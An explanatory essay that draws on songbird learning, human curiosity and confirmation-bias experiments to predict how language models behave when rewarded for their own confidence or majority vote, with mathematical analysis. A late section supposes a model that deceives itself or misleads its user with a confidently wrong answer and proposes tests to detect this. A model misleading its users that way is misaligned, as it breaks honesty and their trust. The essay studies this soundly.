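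The signal seems to change as the song becomes stable. *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* (2026) reanalysed recordings from another laboratory and found dopamine activity at the start of the song at about 89 days of age, but not at 70. In animals that work for food, dopamine activity similarly moves from the reward to the earliest event that predicts it. It is less clear whether the song signal has the same explanation, because no food or outside cue marks a song as successful.

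### Cutting the evaluator out

If a bird evaluates its song by ear, information about sound has to reach its dopamine neurons. Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues (2014), in *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*, traced one route through a region called AIV, which receives input from auditory areas and projects to the dopamine neurons. They destroyed part of AIV in 17 young finches that had heard their tutor but had not yet begun to copy him. The eight birds that lost more than half of the region also lost, on average, 87 per cent of their ability to imitate. Their adult songs were about as different from the tutor's as those of unrelated birds in the colony.

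The birds' songs sounded the same just after the operation as before, and they practised about as much as a comparison group with damage to a neighbouring region. Recordings in other birds support the idea that AIV carries an evaluation. Of 17 neurons that projected to the dopamine system, seven responded to a burst of noise during singing. None of 53 such neurons responded when researchers played the same kind of noise over a recording of the bird's song. AIV also sends output elsewhere, so the learning deficit might not come only from its connection to dopamine neurons. In *Songbird Ventral Pallidum Sends Diverse Performance Error Signals to Dopaminergic Midbrain*, Chen, Puzerey and colleagues (2019) found that another region, the ventral pallidum, also supplies evaluation, including both error signals and predictions of error, and that birds need this region to learn their song.

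Mandelblat-Cerf and colleagues also found that a faulty evaluation can do more harm than none. Finches deafened at 75 to 80 days, when their songs were nearly complete, lost almost all song structure within about a week. Birds that lost AIV at the same age kept their songs over the two weeks of observation. When birds lost both, their songs decayed more slowly than after deafness alone. The decay therefore seems partly active. Without sound, the learning circuit keeps changing the song, but feedback no longer guides the changes.

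The best evidence that dopamine itself matters for correcting errors comes from a different species, the Bengalese finch. Saravanan, Hoffmann and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds*, fitted adults with headphones that replaced their own voice with a version one semitone higher or lower. Over two weeks, intact birds that heard themselves too high lowered their pitch by 0.40 semitones, and those that heard themselves too low raised it by 0.36. Eight birds that had first been injected with a toxin that destroys dopamine fibres in Area X lowered their pitch on average whichever way the headphones shifted it.

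However, birds given the toxin but no pitch shift also sang lower, by 0.19 semitones, so dopamine seems to affect the production of song as well as its correction. The groups were small, and the damage to the fibres was only partial. Removing dopamine from Area X also impairs copying of the tutor's song in juvenile zebra finches, according to a review by Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025), *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds*.

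### How a bird could build its own error signal

A finch hatches without knowing its tutor's song, so it must learn the song before it can evaluate its own attempts. Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Correctness is its own reward* that the same circuit stores the song and later detects departures from it. They tested this in computer simulations that used recordings of real finches.

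The circuit contains excitatory neurons, which send out its signal, and inhibitory neurons, which damp the excitatory ones. It receives the sound the bird is hearing and input from HVC, an area involved in producing song. Each HVC neuron fires at its own moment in the song, so together they work as a clock. Gong and colleagues assume that this clock runs when a juvenile listens to his tutor as well as when he sings. In some recordings from young birds, HVC neurons respond to the tutor's song, which supports the assumption.

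The circuit learns while the tutor sings. In the version that best matched recordings from birds, the connections between excitatory and inhibitory neurons change according to

τ dW/dt = −(W − w₀) + η(r_i − θ_i)(r_j − θ_j)

Here W is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and r_i and r_j are their firing rates, with j's rate taken a moment earlier. The thresholds θ separate active neurons from inactive ones, η sets the strength of learning, and τ makes the change slow. The first term pulls the connection back towards its baseline, w₀, which stops it from growing without limit. The second term strengthens the connection when both neurons are active and weakens it when only one is.

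Suppose the tutor's second syllable excites a particular set of neurons. These neurons excite inhibitory neurons, and the connections in both directions grow stronger. The next time the clock reaches that syllable, the same sound produces more inhibition. After many repetitions the inhibition nearly cancels the excitation, and the circuit is almost silent when it receives the tutor's song.

The circuit now detects errors, although its learning rule contains no measure of error. Gong and colleagues switched learning off and gave the circuit different sounds. The tutor's song produced little firing. White noise laid over a syllable produced more firing the further the sound departed from the tutor's version. With no sound, as in a deaf bird, the circuit produced a weak negative image of the song, because the cancelling signal had no input to cancel.

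This ability develops in two stages. Fast changes in some connections first make firing rise more steeply as the sound departs from what the circuit expects. Slower changes then move the point of least firing from near silence to the tutor's song. When Gong and colleagues scrambled the connections that changed first, the circuit became much less sensitive to error size. When they removed the link between the slower connections and the tutor's song, the point of least firing shifted back towards silence.

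The last step turns the error into a reward. For each syllable s, a simulated singer mixes ready-made pieces of song in proportions a, which it draws at random around its current average, μ. The circuit's average firing, r̄, measures how bad the result was, so the reward is −c·r̄, where c is a constant. The singer also keeps an expected reward, V, for each syllable. After each attempt it calculates

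δ = −c·r̄ − V

μ ← μ + αδ(a − μ)

V ← V + αδ

where α is the learning rate. Take c = 10 and α = 0.1, and suppose that V is −5 and that one of the proportions has an average of 0.50. The singer tries 0.60. If average firing is 0.3, the reward is −3 and δ is +2. The average moves to 0.52 and V to −4.8, so an equally good attempt next time will give a smaller error of +1.8. If firing had been 0.7, δ would have been −2, and the average would have moved to 0.48, away from the attempt. This is the same logic as the reward prediction error, without the term for future reward, because the model treats each syllable separately.

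Using this rule, the simulated singer learned to match all of the tutor's syllables within 2,500 trials. Gong and colleagues tried four versions of the circuit, which differed in where learning took place, and compared them with recordings from adult finches that heard white noise over their song or had lost their hearing. The version with learning in the connections to and from inhibitory neurons fitted best. Gong and colleagues call the model's treatment of sound "at best, a caricature", and the simulated singer assembles pieces of sound, whereas a bird has to control muscles. The simulation shows that a circuit like this could teach a bird to sing, but not that finches have one.

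### A standard that practice does not move

The simulated bird's reward is internal, but it comes from an independent evaluator whose standard was learned from the tutor and does not change with practice. If the circuit had kept learning while the juvenile practised, it would have learned to cancel his own poor song as it had cancelled the tutor's. Its firing would have fallen and the reward would have risen without any improvement in his singing. A reward computed from the current policy can fail in the same way.

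The expected quality, V, does change with practice. It corresponds to the group's mean reward in GRPO, and the memory of the tutor's song corresponds to the answer key. The people who chose between symbols with the scratch card covered also had an expected confidence that changed, but they had no fixed standard like the tutor's song to keep it from drifting.

Real finches seem to keep the standard separate in much this way. *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong* reports that cutting one of the inputs to HVC before a juvenile heard the tutor disrupted learning, but cutting it afterwards did not. The bird seems to need that input to form the memory but not to practise against it. When the headphone experiments ended and intact Bengalese finches heard their true voices again, they typically returned to their old pitch, so two weeks of singing differently had not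 changed their standard.

Outside influences can still change the standard. Lipkind, Zai and colleagues (2017), in *Songbirds work around computational complexity by learning song vocabulary independently of sequence*, gave juveniles that had learned one song a second one to copy, and the birds altered their syllables to match it. What young birds like to hear may influence which standard they adopt. Rodríguez-Saltos, Bhise and colleagues (2023), in *Song preferences predict the quality of vocal learning in zebra finches*, let young males press keys to hear the song of their father or a familiar neighbour. Early in learning, the birds preferred their father's song on average, and the strength of that preference predicted how well they later copied it.

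A fixed standard does not guarantee a good one. A finch with a poor tutor would faithfully learn a poor song.

### Wanting to know

Curiosity is an internal reward for finding something out rather than for performing well. In *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (2009), Min Jeong Kang, Colin Camerer and colleagues scanned people as they read trivia questions, guessed silently, and rated their curiosity and confidence. Activity in the caudate, part of the dorsal striatum, was higher for questions that made people more curious. In a follow-up experiment, people who had guessed wrong remembered the right answer better one to two weeks later if they had been curious about it. People were most curious when they were moderately confident, and less curious when they had no idea or felt certain.

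Matthias Gruber, Bernard Gelman and Charan Ranganath found a related effect in *States of Curiosity Modulate Hippocampus-Dependent Learning via the Dopaminergic Circuit* (2014). When a question made people curious, activity rose in the midbrain and in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. People later remembered the answer better, and they were also better at recognising an unrelated face shown while they waited for it. The benefit therefore came from the state of curiosity as well as from interest in the particular answer.

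Scans can't show that dopamine neurons produced these signals, but recordings from monkeys come closer. In an experiment that Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka published in 2009, monkeys chose between two targets that gave the same chance of a large drink of water. After one target, a symbol showed in advance whether the drink would be large or small. After the other, the symbol didn't predict its size. The monkeys came to prefer the informative target, although knowing earlier could not bring them more water. Dopamine neurons that responded to expected water also fired more when the informative target appeared.

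Confidence rewards a person for already feeling sure, whereas curiosity is greatest while the answer is unknown and fades once it arrives. This contrast is part of the appeal of the curiosity rewards that some researchers have given to artificial learners. But a curious learner still needs a way to check whether an answer is true. In the trivia and monkey experiments, the experimenters made sure that the answers were correct and the symbols were reliable.

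### The pleasure of being right

People's reward regions also respond to success that nobody has confirmed. In *Being Right Is Its Own Reward* (2012), Theodore Satterthwaite and colleagues scanned 304 people aged 8 to 22 during a memory task that involved spotting pictures that matched earlier ones. Even without feedback, the ventral striatum responded more to correct answers than to wrong ones, and the response grew as the task became harder. This fits a signal that compares success with what was expected, since success at a harder task should exceed expectations by more. The response could also reflect effort or attention.

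Studies of insight come closer to showing reward for a thought. Martin Tik and colleagues, in *Ultra-High-Field fMRI Insights on Insight* (2018), gave people three words and asked for a fourth that went with all of them. Participants pressed a button as soon as they felt confident of a solution. Sudden insights came with activity in the dopamine-producing midbrain and the nucleus accumbens, as well as in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Yongtaek Oh, John Kounios and colleagues recorded EEG while people solved anagrams, and reported in *An Insight-Related Neural Reward Signal* (2020) that sudden solutions came with a burst of high-frequency activity, which they attributed to reward. The burst appeared in people who scored high on a questionnaire about sensitivity to reward.

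Even here, the researchers timed their measurements to a button press and relied on participants' own descriptions of how the solution came to them. They did not observe the false starts and half-formed ideas that came before it. The other experiments tell us less about thinking, with measurements timed to a syllable, an eye movement, a trivia question or a choice. The brain's response when someone finds an answer might strengthen the line of thought that led there, or only the memory of the answer. To tell which, researchers would have to test whether people use the same kind of reasoning on a new problem, and whether they do so more often after a stronger response. These studies did not test that.

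## How self-rewarded beliefs go wrong in people, and what that predicts for models

A finch judges its song against a memory that practice does not change. People often have no such fixed standard, and once they have made a choice or feel sure of a belief, they tend to weigh new evidence differently.

### Good news about one's own choice

In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (2017), Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues had two groups of 20 adults choose repeatedly between the two symbols in a pair, winning or losing a point each time. In one pair, both symbols won half the time, so neither was better. In two other pairs, one symbol won 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. In the last pair, the odds were 83 and 17 per cent for 12 trials and then switched. One group saw only the result of the symbol they had picked, while the other also saw the result of the symbol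 they had not picked.

The model that Palminteri and colleagues fitted to the choices keeps a value, Q, for each symbol. It moves Q towards each result, R, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss:

Q ← Q + α₊(R − Q) after a result better than expected

Q ← Q + α₋(R − Q) after a result worse than expected

An even-handed learner would have the same learning rate, α, in both cases. In the first group, the rate was higher for good results (p = 0.03), which could mean that people learn more from good news in general or only from news that supports their choice. The second group's results supported the second explanation, because people learned more from wins than losses for the symbol they had chosen, but more from losses than wins for the symbol they had rejected (p < 0.001). A model with one learning rate for confirming results and another for contradicting ones fitted best. It also beat a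 model in which people simply tend to repeat their choices, the kind of rival explanation that Ptasczynski and colleagues had to consider for choices made with the scratch card covered.

The equations show how large the resulting error can be. A symbol that wins half the time is worth 0 on average. If someone keeps choosing it, wins push its value up by α₊(1 − Q), losses push it down by α₋(1 + Q), and the two are equally common. On average the value settles where the pushes balance:

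Q = (α₊ − α₋) / (α₊ + α₋)

If someone learns at a rate of 0.3 from good outcomes and 0.1 from bad ones, the difference between the rates divided by their sum is 0.5. That is the value an even-handed learner would give a symbol that won 75 per cent of the time. Palminteri and colleagues used the same fraction to measure each person's bias, and it averaged 0.76 in the more biased half of the first group. With enough trials, someone with that bias would come to treat a coin toss as if it won 88 per cent of the time.

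More biased people settled more firmly on one of two equally good symbols (r = 0.54 in the first group and 0.46 in the second). They also made fewer correct choices after the odds switched (r = −0.66 and −0.47), although they did as well as the others when the odds stayed the same. The researchers estimated each person's bias from these same choices, so the correlations describe the bias's effects but don't independently test for it. Still, the experiment suggests that accurate feedback isn't always enough to keep beliefs accurate, because these people got it on all 192 trials.

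### Confidence and contrary evidence

People might discount a lost point because they dislike losing. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) used a task that gave participants little reason to like or dislike either answer. Participants judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right and rated their confidence. They then saw a second cloud, which always moved in the first cloud's true direction, and judged again. Participants who had been wrong the first time could only benefit from seeing the second cloud.

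Rollwage and colleagues also found a way to make people more confident without making them more accurate. In one version of the first cloud, 5 per cent of the dots moved the wrong way, and in the other 15 per cent did. The computer adjusted the number moving the right way until people did equally well on both, so the second version had more dots moving in each direction. In the first study, of 28 people, the second version raised confidence by 2.4 percentage points and left accuracy almost unchanged. People whose confidence rose more also tended to have a larger fall in changes of mind (r = −0.69), and two further studies, with 23 and 25 people, found the same relation. The reviewers of the experiment with blurred stripes had asked for a manipulation of this kind. However, Rollwage and colleagues measured changes of mind within a trial, not learning, and the average rise in confidence was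 small.

Confident people may have a good reason to change their minds less, because the first cloud may have given them stronger evidence. To separate this from bias, the researchers used a model in which people add up noisy evidence until the total reaches a limit for one of the choices. Strong earlier evidence would start the second total closer to the limit for the original choice, while bias would make the total grow more slowly when the new evidence pointed the other way. Confidence had both effects, and the slowing was larger.

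In the third study, the researchers recorded the brain's magnetic fields with magnetoencephalography (MEG). They trained a program to predict a person's choice from brain activity during the first cloud, then applied it to activity during the second. After a confident choice, the brain's signal moved readily towards the right answer if the second cloud supported the choice, but barely moved if the cloud contradicted it. The comparison relied on people's reported confidence, so another difference between confident and unconfident trials could have contributed.

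The lost evidence may still be in the brain. In another MEG study, *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, people judged the source of a sequence of samples and committed to an answer halfway through. Their parietal cortex encoded later contradicting samples precisely, but those samples had little influence on the final estimate. The two studies are compatible if the first study's program tracked the emerging decision rather than the raw evidence.

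Confidence does not always favour the chosen side, though. *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making* (Boldt, Sun and Desender, 2025) reanalysed nine datasets in which 176 people in total judged the average colour of eight shapes. When people rated their confidence, they gave too much weight to the shapes that conflicted with their answer. This finding is about the evidence behind a choice, not evidence that arrives afterwards, but it shows that the direction of the bias depends on the task.

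### Hearing what one expects

In these experiments, confidence reduced the effect of real evidence, but expectation can also produce confidence without any evidence. Schmack, Bosc and colleagues (2021), in *Striatal dopamine mediates hallucination-like perception in mice*, trained mice to detect a signal and counted how often they confidently reported one that had not occurred. The mice showed their confidence by how much time they would invest to earn a reward (MindBlog, 2021). People did a version of the task with a slider, and those who reported more hallucinations in everyday life made more confident false detections.

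The mice made more of these errors after a dose of ketamine, which can cause hallucinations in people, and when they had more reason to expect a signal. Dopamine levels in two parts of the striatum before the signal was due also predicted the errors. Adam Kepecs, one of the researchers, told WashU Medicine that he thinks higher baseline dopamine makes an animal rely more on what it already believes.

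An animal that invests more time may be hoping for a reward without having heard anything. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* argues more generally that expecting a reward can bias a report without a true percept. Either way, the animal acts with confidence that did not come from the sound. A learner using the rule from the model of learning to see stripes would therefore make such false alarms more likely.

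### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

One evolutionary account treats such errors as useful. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, William von Hippel and Robert Trivers (2011) argue that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. Someone who believes a falsehood has no lie to hide, so he is less likely to give himself away. He also avoids the mental effort of keeping up a lie and may face less punishment if the truth comes out. People who think too well of themselves can also gain social advantages by showing more confidence than they should. Von Hippel and Trivers explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived by pointing to divisions within the mind, such as the one between conscious and unconscious memories.

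The psychologist Steven Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, finds this convincing where there is an audience to fool, but objects to extending it to optimism, confidence and self-motivation, where there is none. He says self-deception requires two representations of the same fact, one accurate and the other systematically inaccurate, and the part of the system with the accurate one must control what the other part can find out. A thermostat that reads too low has only an inaccurate representation, so it isn't deceiving itself. Pinker doubts that many supposed examples of self-deception pass this test. He asks, for instance, what evidence there is that the brains of people who think they are better looking than they are also hold an accurate picture.

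Pinker's second objection is that false confidence is a poor way to motivate anyone. Suppose a venture is worth trying even though its chance of success is only 35 per cent. Someone who acts only on chances above 50 per cent would have to be deluded into thinking the chance was 70 per cent. It would be simpler to lower the threshold to 30 per cent and keep the estimate accurate. The inflated estimate would mislead every other decision that used it, just as a thermometer set to read too high to make its owner dress lightly would also lead him to leave his plants out in a frost. Likewise, if a language model gives up too easily on hard questions, its developers could lower the confidence it needs before attempting an answer, without raising the confidence itself.

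### Why reward mostly leaves beliefs alone

Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain and AI safety, thinks that reward can distort beliefs even when there is no one to fool. He regards the evolutionary account as probably true to some degree but considers motivated reasoning a more basic consequence of how brains learn. In *Valence & Beliefs*, he describes a brain signal that keeps appealing thoughts and plans going and discards unappealing ones. Since this amounts to rewarding pleasant thoughts, he must first explain why people don't engage in wishful thinking all the time, such as by repeatedly opening an empty wallet and expecting to find it full of cash.

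His answer is that the brain uses reward to train choices but trains beliefs by predicting what the senses will report next, so looking inside the wallet corrects a belief even if the news is unwelcome. *Reward Is Not Enough*, an earlier essay by Byrnes, describes a hypothetical man whose whole brain learns from bad experiences. While camping, he hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Afterwards he finds camping less appealing, as intended, but he is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system is less likely to recognise a spider.

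Real brains avoid the worst of this, but reward can still influence which evidence a person sees. In Byrnes's example, someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent can't simply decide to believe it, but he can search for news about violent socialists, read the first 50 stories, and come to believe it sincerely. People also tend not to think about how their plans might fail, because doing so is unpleasant. Anxious parents are an exception, since they imagine disasters they don't want. Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention, which reward doesn't control.

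Astral Codex Ten's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar argument. Turning to see whether a yellowish blob is a lion is an action, so an unpleasant result could teach a person not to turn. Most people would turn anyway, but people who suspect they are behind on their taxes often put off checking.

These arguments are theoretical, and experiments support them only in part. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* describes people choosing their evidence in the way Byrnes's loophole requires. But the second group in Palminteri and colleagues' experiment could not choose, because the screen showed both results, and they still learned less from the unwelcome ones. Perhaps they paid less attention to those results, but a study would have to measure attention directly to show this. Rollwage and colleagues also found the strongest bias in people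 who were already confident. They take this as a reason to doubt that people distort evidence because they need certainty.

Byrnes expects future AI systems to have some motivated reasoning if they can direct their own thinking and choose what to learn from. He thinks OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) can't fully do this. He also thinks a sufficiently capable system would learn habits that correct the bias, because accurate beliefs are useful.

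A language model trained on its own confidence is in some ways more like the man with the spider than the man searching the news. The same probabilities express what the model predicts and determine what it writes, so a reward for confidence changes them directly, and the model has no separate system of beliefs that the reward doesn't affect.

### When a biased learner does better

Confirmation bias may be common partly because it protects a good choice from noise. Suppose a person has a learning rate of 0.3 for results that confirm their choice and 0.1 for results that contradict it. They see the results for both symbols on every trial and have settled on the better symbol of the 75 and 25 per cent pair. The symbols' true values are +0.5 and −0.5, but by the same calculation as before, the person comes to value them at +0.8 and −0.8. The wider gap makes them less likely to choose the worse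 symbol by mistake. The bias does harm when the odds change, or when the person has settled on the wrong symbol.

*Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* found that moderate bias helped simulated groups, and it describes earlier research that found benefits for individuals. Rollwage and Fleming (2021), in *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition*, found in simulations that the value of the bias depends on how well the learner can tell when it is wrong. A learner with that ability can ignore contrary evidence when it is right and look for more evidence when it senses a mistake.

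Other researchers see the bias as a side effect of something useful. Simon and Read, in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, attribute it to the way people fit their beliefs into a coherent whole. This usually serves them well but goes wrong when one element has too much weight. *Building worlds of your own* warns that a person who revised every belief after every experience could become unstable. Palminteri and colleagues suggest that discounting one's mistakes may support self-esteem and confidence, which could benefit people outside the laboratory.

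### Five predictions for models

The experiments on people and animals suggest five predictions about models trained on internal reward. Only the third is close to a claim about machines in the sources.

1. **Confidence rises with practice whether or not accuracy does.** The support comes from the covered scratch card, where people's confidence rose and their accuracy stayed flat. The extension to models is an inference. If the reward is self-certainty, a rise in self-certainty shows only that training worked as designed. A better test is whether other kinds of confidence rise too, such as the percentage a model gives when asked how sure it is. The prediction would fail if confidence rose only on questions where the model became more accurate.

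2. **Existing leanings grow stronger, right or wrong.** People who chose between two equal symbols came to prefer one of them, and the arithmetic of learning from confidence pushes a wrong preference as readily as a right one. The extension to models is again an inference, but a short one for majority-vote reward. If six of ten sampled responses end in the right answer, training favours that answer, and if six of ten end in the same wrong answer, training favours that one instead. The gains should therefore come on questions that the model already tends to get right. Accuracy could rise overall while falling on the questions where the model most needs to improve.

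3. **An independent evaluator keeps teaching, while one that moves with the behaviour stops.** The simulated finch learned from a memory of its tutor that stayed fixed during practice. Byrnes describes a similar arrangement in people, in which the brainstem and hypothalamus, which help to calculate reward, do more or less no learning. He thinks it would go badly if the brain trained them to maximise their own signal. He also suggests that the part of an AI system that reports to people should have a separate reward, one that does not depend on success at the system's main task. This is advice about a future general AI, so applying it to a language model rewarded for confidence still takes an inference. If the prediction is right, a rising reward would not show that a model was still learning.

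4. **Reward measured against expected confidence fades as confidence becomes expected.** This follows from the confidence prediction error. The average learning rate that fitted the people choosing symbols was 0.14. At that rate, someone who expects a confidence of 0.50 and is suddenly always 0.80 confident starts with an error of 0.30, and ten trials later it has shrunk to about 0.07. Whether this happens in models is an inference, and it depends on the training rule. Because GRPO usually divides by the spread, confidence scores of 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, and so do scores of 0.950, 0.951, 0.952 and 0.953. The push towards more confidence can therefore continue at full strength after the differences in confidence have become tiny. The prediction is safer when the trainer leaves out the division.

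5. **Occasional outside feedback corrects drift.** Byrnes notes that most people don't fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. Politics is different, since a false belief there usually costs its holder nothing directly. A commenter who has run neuroscience experiments with monkeys makes a related point in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*: without clear feedback, what people would gain from being right outweighs how likely they are to be right. Palminteri and colleagues' experiment limits this prediction, because people discounted unwelcome feedback even when it came on every trial. For models, the prediction is an inference. GRPO does not discount unwelcome marks, but if training on confidence has made the right answer so rare that the model no longer samples it, a checker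 has nothing to reward. A little checking throughout training should then work better than a lot at the end.

### What would count as self-deception in a model

A model can be badly overconfident without deceiving itself. Suppose a model correctly gives 210 as the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20, but after training on its own confidence it gives 190 and is almost certain of it. If nothing in the trained model still indicates that 190 is wrong, the training has replaced a correct belief with a false one. By Pinker's test, this is only an error, because self-deception requires the model to have accurate information about the answer when it gives the wrong one.

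Researchers could look for that information by asking the trained model, in a new conversation, to check whether 190 is right. They could also train a small classifier on the model's internal activity, using other questions with known answers, to predict which of its answers are wrong, and then apply it to this one. Either method might show that the model has the means to reject its answer. But that wouldn't establish self-deception, since a student who misses a mistake she could have found by rereading her work is only careless. The people in the MEG study of parietal cortex may be in a similar position. Their brains encoded the contrary evidence and made little use of it, but the study doesn't show that one part of the mind was keeping it from another.

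Pinker's other condition, control over what the rest of the system can find out, is harder to test. In a reasoning model, a good place to look is the written reasoning, because the model bases its later steps on it. A careless model would skip checks on right and wrong answers alike. If the model is deceiving itself, then on questions of similar difficulty it should skip the check more often when the classifier marks its answer as wrong, and then give that answer with high confidence. Researchers should also be able to change how often it skips the check by altering the internal activity that the classifier reads. If the pattern appeared only after training on internal reward, and not in a copy trained with a verifier, the internal reward would be the likely cause.

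Even then, the model might be misleading its user and not itself. One way to tell is to give it a later task that depends on the answer and reward it for getting that task right. A model that had misled only its user should go back to 210, whereas a self-deceived one would keep using 190.

Von Hippel and Trivers's theory also suggests that self-deception is most likely when it helps a learner convince someone who can spot a lie. Self-certainty and majority-vote reward involve no such audience, so on this account they should mostly produce ordinary errors rather than self-deception. A learned judge that penalizes signs of doubt in a model's reasoning is much more like the audience in the theory, even though its reward comes from outside the model.

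## The mathematics of rewarding a model for its own confidence

The predictions for models came from experiments on people and animals, whose rewards researchers have to infer from behaviour or brain activity. The trainer of a language model chooses the reward formula, so researchers can work out mathematically what a reward for confidence should do. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*No Free Lunch*, 2025) and He and colleagues both conclude that it should make a model surer of whatever it already prefers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, 2026) accept this for a single question, but reply that training on one question also changes the model's answers to others.

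### Four scores for the same response

Suppose a response has T tokens. Before choosing each one, the model gives a probability π(v) to every token v in its vocabulary, which has V tokens in all. Trainers turn these probabilities, or the answers that result from them, into rewards such as these:

Self-certainty = (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ π)

Token entropy reward = −(1/T) Σ H(π)

Sequence probability = the product of the probabilities of the tokens that the model chose

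Majority vote = 1 if the response's final answer is the most common one in its group, 0 if not

Both sums run over the T positions in the response. H is entropy, and the minus sign means that low entropy earns a high reward. U is the uniform distribution, in which every token has a probability of 1/V. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from it:

KL(U ‖ π) = Σ (1/V) log[(1/V) / π(v)]

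This sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and it comes to 0 when π is uniform.

The four scores can disagree about which response is more confident. Take a vocabulary of four tokens and two responses of two tokens each. At both positions in response A, the model gives the four tokens probabilities of 85, 5, 5 and 5 per cent, and it chooses the likeliest. At both positions in response B, the probabilities are 49, 49, 1 and 1 per cent, and it chooses one of the leading two. A third response in the group reaches the same final answer as B. With logarithms in base 2, the scores are:

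| Reward | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 1.30 | 1.84 |
| Token entropy reward | −0.85 | −1.14 |
| Sequence probability | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Majority vote | 0 | 1 |

Self-certainty is higher for B, although most people would call the model more confident in A, where one token was clearly the most likely each time. This is because the formula gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, and in B the model gives two of the four almost no probability. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, nearly all of them unlikely at any point, so the score depends heavily on how low their probabilities are.

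Multiplying token probabilities also penalises long responses. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.99 each give a sequence probability of 0.90, and 100 of them give 0.37. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. But an average improves when a response includes more tokens that are easy to predict. If 10 tokens have an average entropy of 0.5 bits, adding 10 repetitive ones at 0.01 bits lowers the average to about 0.26 without improving the reasoning.

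### Why entropy falls

Under the token entropy reward, the expected reward equals minus the model's average entropy, so training that raises the expected reward lowers the average entropy.

For self-certainty, Zhang and colleagues use a simplified learner called a tabular softmax policy. It keeps a separate score, θ, for every possible output to every question, and converts the scores into probabilities by

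π(y) = e^θ(y) / Σ e^θ

where the sum covers all the possible outputs. A small update to the scores, Δθ, then changes the entropy by approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δθ)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Entropy therefore falls if the update raises the scores of likely outputs more than those of unlikely ones. Calculating which change in the scores would increase self-certainty fastest gives

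Δθ(y) = η[π(y) − 1/N]

where N is the number of possible outputs and η sets the size of the step. An output with a probability above 1/N gains and one below it loses, so the covariance is positive and entropy falls, except when all the outputs are equally likely.

Suppose three possible answers have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. With η = 1, their scores change by +0.27, −0.03 and −0.23. The probabilities become 68, 25 and 7 per cent, and entropy falls from 1.30 to 1.15 bits. If the second answer is correct, the model has become more certain even though its chance of answering correctly has fallen from 30 to 25 per cent.

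The argument is similar when the reward is sequence probability averaged over length. Zhang and colleagues assume that each update adds η times an output's advantage to its score. Since the reward rises with the logarithm of the output's probability, likely outputs generally gain the most.

These proofs simplify training in two ways. They assume a tabular learner, which cannot transfer anything from one question to another as real models do. The proof for self-certainty also adjusts the scores directly to increase confidence, whereas GRPO treats each confidence score as a fixed number and makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The proof therefore shows the direction of the reward's effect, but not how quickly entropy would fall in a real run.

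Falling entropy isn't necessarily a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues cite a formula, R = −a·exp(H) + b, that other researchers fitted to training with a verifier. In it, performance (R) rises as entropy (H) falls. A model that learns to solve problems has good reason to become more certain, but the formula does not imply that making a model more certain would teach it to solve them.

### A vote between two answers

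Suppose that a question has only two possible answers, the model gives the right one with probability p, and the trainer samples three responses. The vote is right if at least two of them are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If the model is right 60 per cent of the time, the vote is right 64.8 per cent of the time. If the model is right 40 per cent of the time, the vote is right only 35.2 per cent of the time. To see where this leads, suppose that after each round of training the model gives the right answer as often as the last round of votes did:

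| Rounds of training | Model that starts at 60% | Model that starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 28.4% |
| 3 | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| 4 | 89.9% | 10.1% |

Average accuracy over a set of questions can hide the decline shown in the second column. If the model starts with a 60 per cent chance of answering each of three questions correctly and a 40 per cent chance on a fourth, its average accuracy rises from 55 to 70 per cent over the four rounds, even though by the end it rarely gives the right answer to the fourth.

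Sampling more responses makes the vote a more reliable guide to the answer the model prefers, whether or not that answer is correct. With two possible answers and 15 responses, the vote is right 79 per cent of the time if the model's single responses are right 60 per cent of the time, and 21 per cent of the time if they are right 40 per cent of the time. When there are many possible answers, though, the vote can be right even if most responses are wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10 per cent of the time, the right answer will usually be the most common in a large group of responses.

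These figures overstate the accuracy of the votes that change the model in GRPO. Three identical answers produce no update, so the model learns only from groups that split two to one. In those groups, the majority is right exactly as often as the model is, 60 per cent of the time in one case and 40 per cent in the other. Training on these votes makes a small preference grow without adding information about which answer is correct.

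### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They start from a common training objective, the expected reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the model and a reference copy of it. If the reward, r, stayed fixed, the best policy would multiply the reference model's probability of each response by e^(r/β) and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

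Under majority vote, r is 1 for responses with the winning answer and 0 for the rest. If p is the total probability of the responses with the winning answer, the best policy raises it to

p* = p·e^(1/β) / [p·e^(1/β) + (1 − p)]

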